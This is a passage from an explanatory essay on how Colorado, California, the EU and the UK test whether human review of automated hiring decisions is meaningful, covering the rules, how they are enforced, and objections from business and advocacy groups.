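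Evidence of a contrary decision is the weakest item on the list because, like an override rate, it doesn't show whether the manager examined the applicants. An employer could produce such evidence by telling managers to skip the top name now and then, which would harm applicants without showing that the managers had used any judgement. A regulator would learn much more from a manager's reasons for disagreeing than from the fact that the manager disagreed.

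The August draft offered two standards for material influence, each with its own presumption and grounds for rebuttal, and asked the public which to adopt. In the view of the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the second would be easier for employers to satisfy. The attorney general chose it in October. The October draft also applied the presumption only if the output was "consistent with the outcome". As Staney quotes it, the November presumption depends on whether the employer reviewed the output, and a decision contrary to the output is now a ground for rebuttal.

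The presumption determines only whether the law covers the decision. An employer that fails to rebut it has not necessarily discriminated or done anything wrong, but it must give applicants the notices and rights that the law provides. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) explains that existing discrimination law continues to apply, so an employer that rebuts the presumption can still lose a discrimination case.

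### Asking for a human review in Colorado

If the law covers Erik's decision, his employer must send each rejected applicant a disclosure within 30 days explaining the software's role. The August draft also required employers to describe the role of any human reviewers. In its example, an employer gave the automated score the same weight as the scores from staff who had interviewed the candidate. To write a disclosure like that, Erik's employer would have to admit that no human had considered the applicants or falsely claim that someone had.

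An applicant who asks for more information must get it within 15 days. If she asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. The law requires the reviewer to be trained and to have authority to override the decision. The rules include guidance for employers on when providing a review is commercially reasonable.

AI "may not assist" in this review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* shows that the August draft already had such a ban. The ban should keep the second reviewer from relying on the software that misled the first, but it also excludes some useful checks. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians did better when ratings from other language models warned them about bad advice, and a Colorado reviewer apparently couldn't use a similar warning. The ban also doesn't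 stop the second reviewer from learning what the first decided, and she may be reluctant to contradict a colleague.

### Whether Colorado's rules are in force

Neither the law nor the rules applied at the start of December 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. On 3 December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final.

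It is less clear whether anyone will be able to enforce them in January. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original 2024 law in April 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to the compliance company KPA. KPA considers that the new law has removed the case's immediate practical effect. But *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended. Staney reported the same in December, and said the suspension would last until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge.

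The more recent reports are probably more reliable on whether the order still stands. Even so, a pause in enforcement doesn't repeal the law, and an employer that kept no records of its reviews can't create honest ones afterwards.

Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, so an applicant who thinks her human review was a sham can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under it herself. Employers generally get 60 days to correct a violation before a case is brought, but Venable points out that this grace period isn't guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations and ends in 2030.

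### Which conditions the tests name

The laws agree most on the reviewer's authority and competence. They differ more on whether the reviewer must consider anything besides the system's output. Only Colorado's adopted rules list time among their main conditions.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Other information | Enough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
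| ICO's central question | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| California | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Colorado (grounds for rebuttal) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A condition can matter under a legal test that doesn't name it. A British manager with five seconds per applicant can hardly exercise real influence, and the "support" that the AI Act requires could include a reasonable workload. But employers can argue about what those words imply, whereas in Colorado an employer that wants to rely on the time a reviewer had must produce evidence of it.

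None of these conditions mentions performance targets. Suppose Farah's employer gives her a bonus for filling vacancies within a week, or marks her down whenever she departs from the ranking. She would still have authority, expertise and access to the work samples, and she might have time to read them, but the easiest thing would be to do as Erik does. Colorado comes closest to covering this, since a target that leaves her too little time would undermine the employer's evidence, but a penalty for disagreement wouldn't take up any of her time. The ICO could treat the penalty as a limit on her discretion, but only if it found out about it. Ofcom's codes deal with targets directly, but they concern content moderation.

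### Applicants whom nobody saw

Suppose 200 people apply for Farah's vacancy, and the software shows her only the ten with the highest scores. She reviews those ten as carefully as before and hires one. If each rejection counts as a separate decision, she was involved in nine of them, and the software made the other 190.

On that view, the 190 have a strong case under Article 22, since nobody with authority considered any data about them. They would have a similar case in Britain, because no one could influence their rejections before they took effect. California's rules should also apply, because no person analysed their results, though the exception for hiring tools could still deny them an appeal. An employer would reply that Farah made one decision, to hire the best person she saw, and that she could have asked for the full list. The SCHUFA judgment weakens this reply, because the court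 considered how much depended on the score, not only who made the final choice.

Colorado's August draft addressed these applicants by extending the presumption to outputs that constrain a decision-maker's options or screen what they see (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). The November presumption that Staney quotes fits them less well, because it covers outputs the employer has "reviewed" and Farah never saw the 190 scores. Even without a presumption, a score that removes someone from consideration clearly affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it.

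Employers that use a fixed minimum score may be able to rebut the presumption, since the October draft let them do so by showing that they had applied the cut-off consistently. Consistency protects well against favouritism, but a cut-off at 75 would treat Ana's garbled interview the same way every time.

The AI Act covers software that filters applications, but its oversight duties don't require anyone to read a sample of those ranked below the cutoff. In practice, the Colorado disclosure may help these applicants most. They often don't know that software ranked them, and a letter that tells them so and explains how to request a human review could lead a person to open their application for the first time.

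### The objections from business

In October, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that Colorado's presumption penalised employers for having accurate software. He wrote that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption "by design". He thought this would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions.

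A simple calculation supports part of his argument. Suppose a careful manager and the software each judge 95% of applicants correctly as suitable or unsuitable, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90.5%, of applicants. A manager who copies the software always agrees with it. Agreement on one applicant is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the manager is copying, so it is very weak evidence of copying.

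Agreement is equally poor evidence of independence. Somebody has to produce better evidence, and the employer has the interview notes and the software's logs. That is a good reason to put the burden on employers, as long as honest ones can meet it. The November wording that Staney quotes also answers the narrower complaint, since the presumption no longer seems to depend on agreement. But the attorney general removed the penalty for agreement by broadening the presumption, which now applies even to a manager who saw the score and rejected it.

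The technology industry's main complaint is that Colorado's threshold is too broad. CCIA (2026), a trade association, compared the state's "non-de minimis" threshold with California's, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. It wanted Colorado to exempt general-purpose AI tools whenever a person keeps full authority over the decision. That would exempt Erik's employer, because Erik had full authority but didn't use it. A narrower exemption for managers who also review other evidence would be much easier to defend, and the grounds for rebuttal already come close to providing one.

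Crenshaw also asked the state to leave out tools that only apply fixed rules set by people, because they exercise no discretion. This is reasonable for a check on whether an applicant holds a required licence. It is less reasonable for a cut-off of 75 on a machine-learning score, because nobody chose what earns that score, even though a person set the cut-off.

Cost is harder to assess because, as Crenshaw complained, the state had published no figures. Keeping records need not be expensive. If an employer had 100 vacancies a year with ten candidates for each, and managers took three minutes to write a note on every candidate, the notes would take 50 hours a year. Reviews on request could take more time. If the employer rejected 10,000 people a year and 2% of them asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would take another 100 hours, or more if the letters encouraged many people to ask.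 Employers whose managers had not been reading applications at all would face the largest expense, but that does not seem to be a fault in the rules.

AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that businesses could have two months or less between the final rules and the date they take effect. In that time, businesses would have to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to the primary evidence and set up ways to track their work. Groups from technology, banking and other industries raised the tight timetable again at the October hearing, along with possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

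The attorney general's office replied that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapted. Crenshaw pointed out that this statement does not bind the office later, and asked for at least twelve months or a formal grace period. His objection is reasonable, since the adopted rules gave employers about six weeks. A hurried employer is also more likely to copy a standard form than to change how its managers work. Briefly delaying the human reviews, but starting the notices on time, would have met much of this objection while keeping applicants informed.

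### The objection that paperwork is enough

Privacy and consumer advocates wanted stronger rules. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay filed joint comments, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made a more specific proposal in a filed comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argued that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it, and that employers should keep records of what their reviewers actually considered.

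Without such records, an employer can pass a test that depends on evidence of review just by filling in forms. Erik could ask a language model to write plausible notes about ten applicants, and his employer could add his training certificate and a policy that gives him full authority. Together, these documents would suggest a proper review, whether or not he had done one. Employers have a strong incentive to do this because, if they succeed, they owe applicants neither disclosure nor a second look. The incentive grows as the grounds for rebuttal become easier to satisfy.

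Employers can answer that any rule based on evidence is open to fraud, and that inventing records turns a careless decision into a deliberate violation. They can also object that detailed logs of what managers read would be workplace surveillance, and that managers might open files only to create a record. NaviHealth's audits of its coordinators' conversations show that the worry about surveillance is reasonable.

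A regulator can discourage fake reviews without monitoring every manager. It could pick a few vacancies at random, compare the manager's notes with the software's record of which applications he opened, and ask him about two or three of the candidates. Erik's notes would be in order, but the log would show that he had opened none of the applications. To catch a manager who opened all ten but read none, the regulator would need something like the ICO's deliberately misleading cases. None of these laws requires employers to show that their reviewers catch mistakes, though Green wants agencies to show this before they rely on human oversight.
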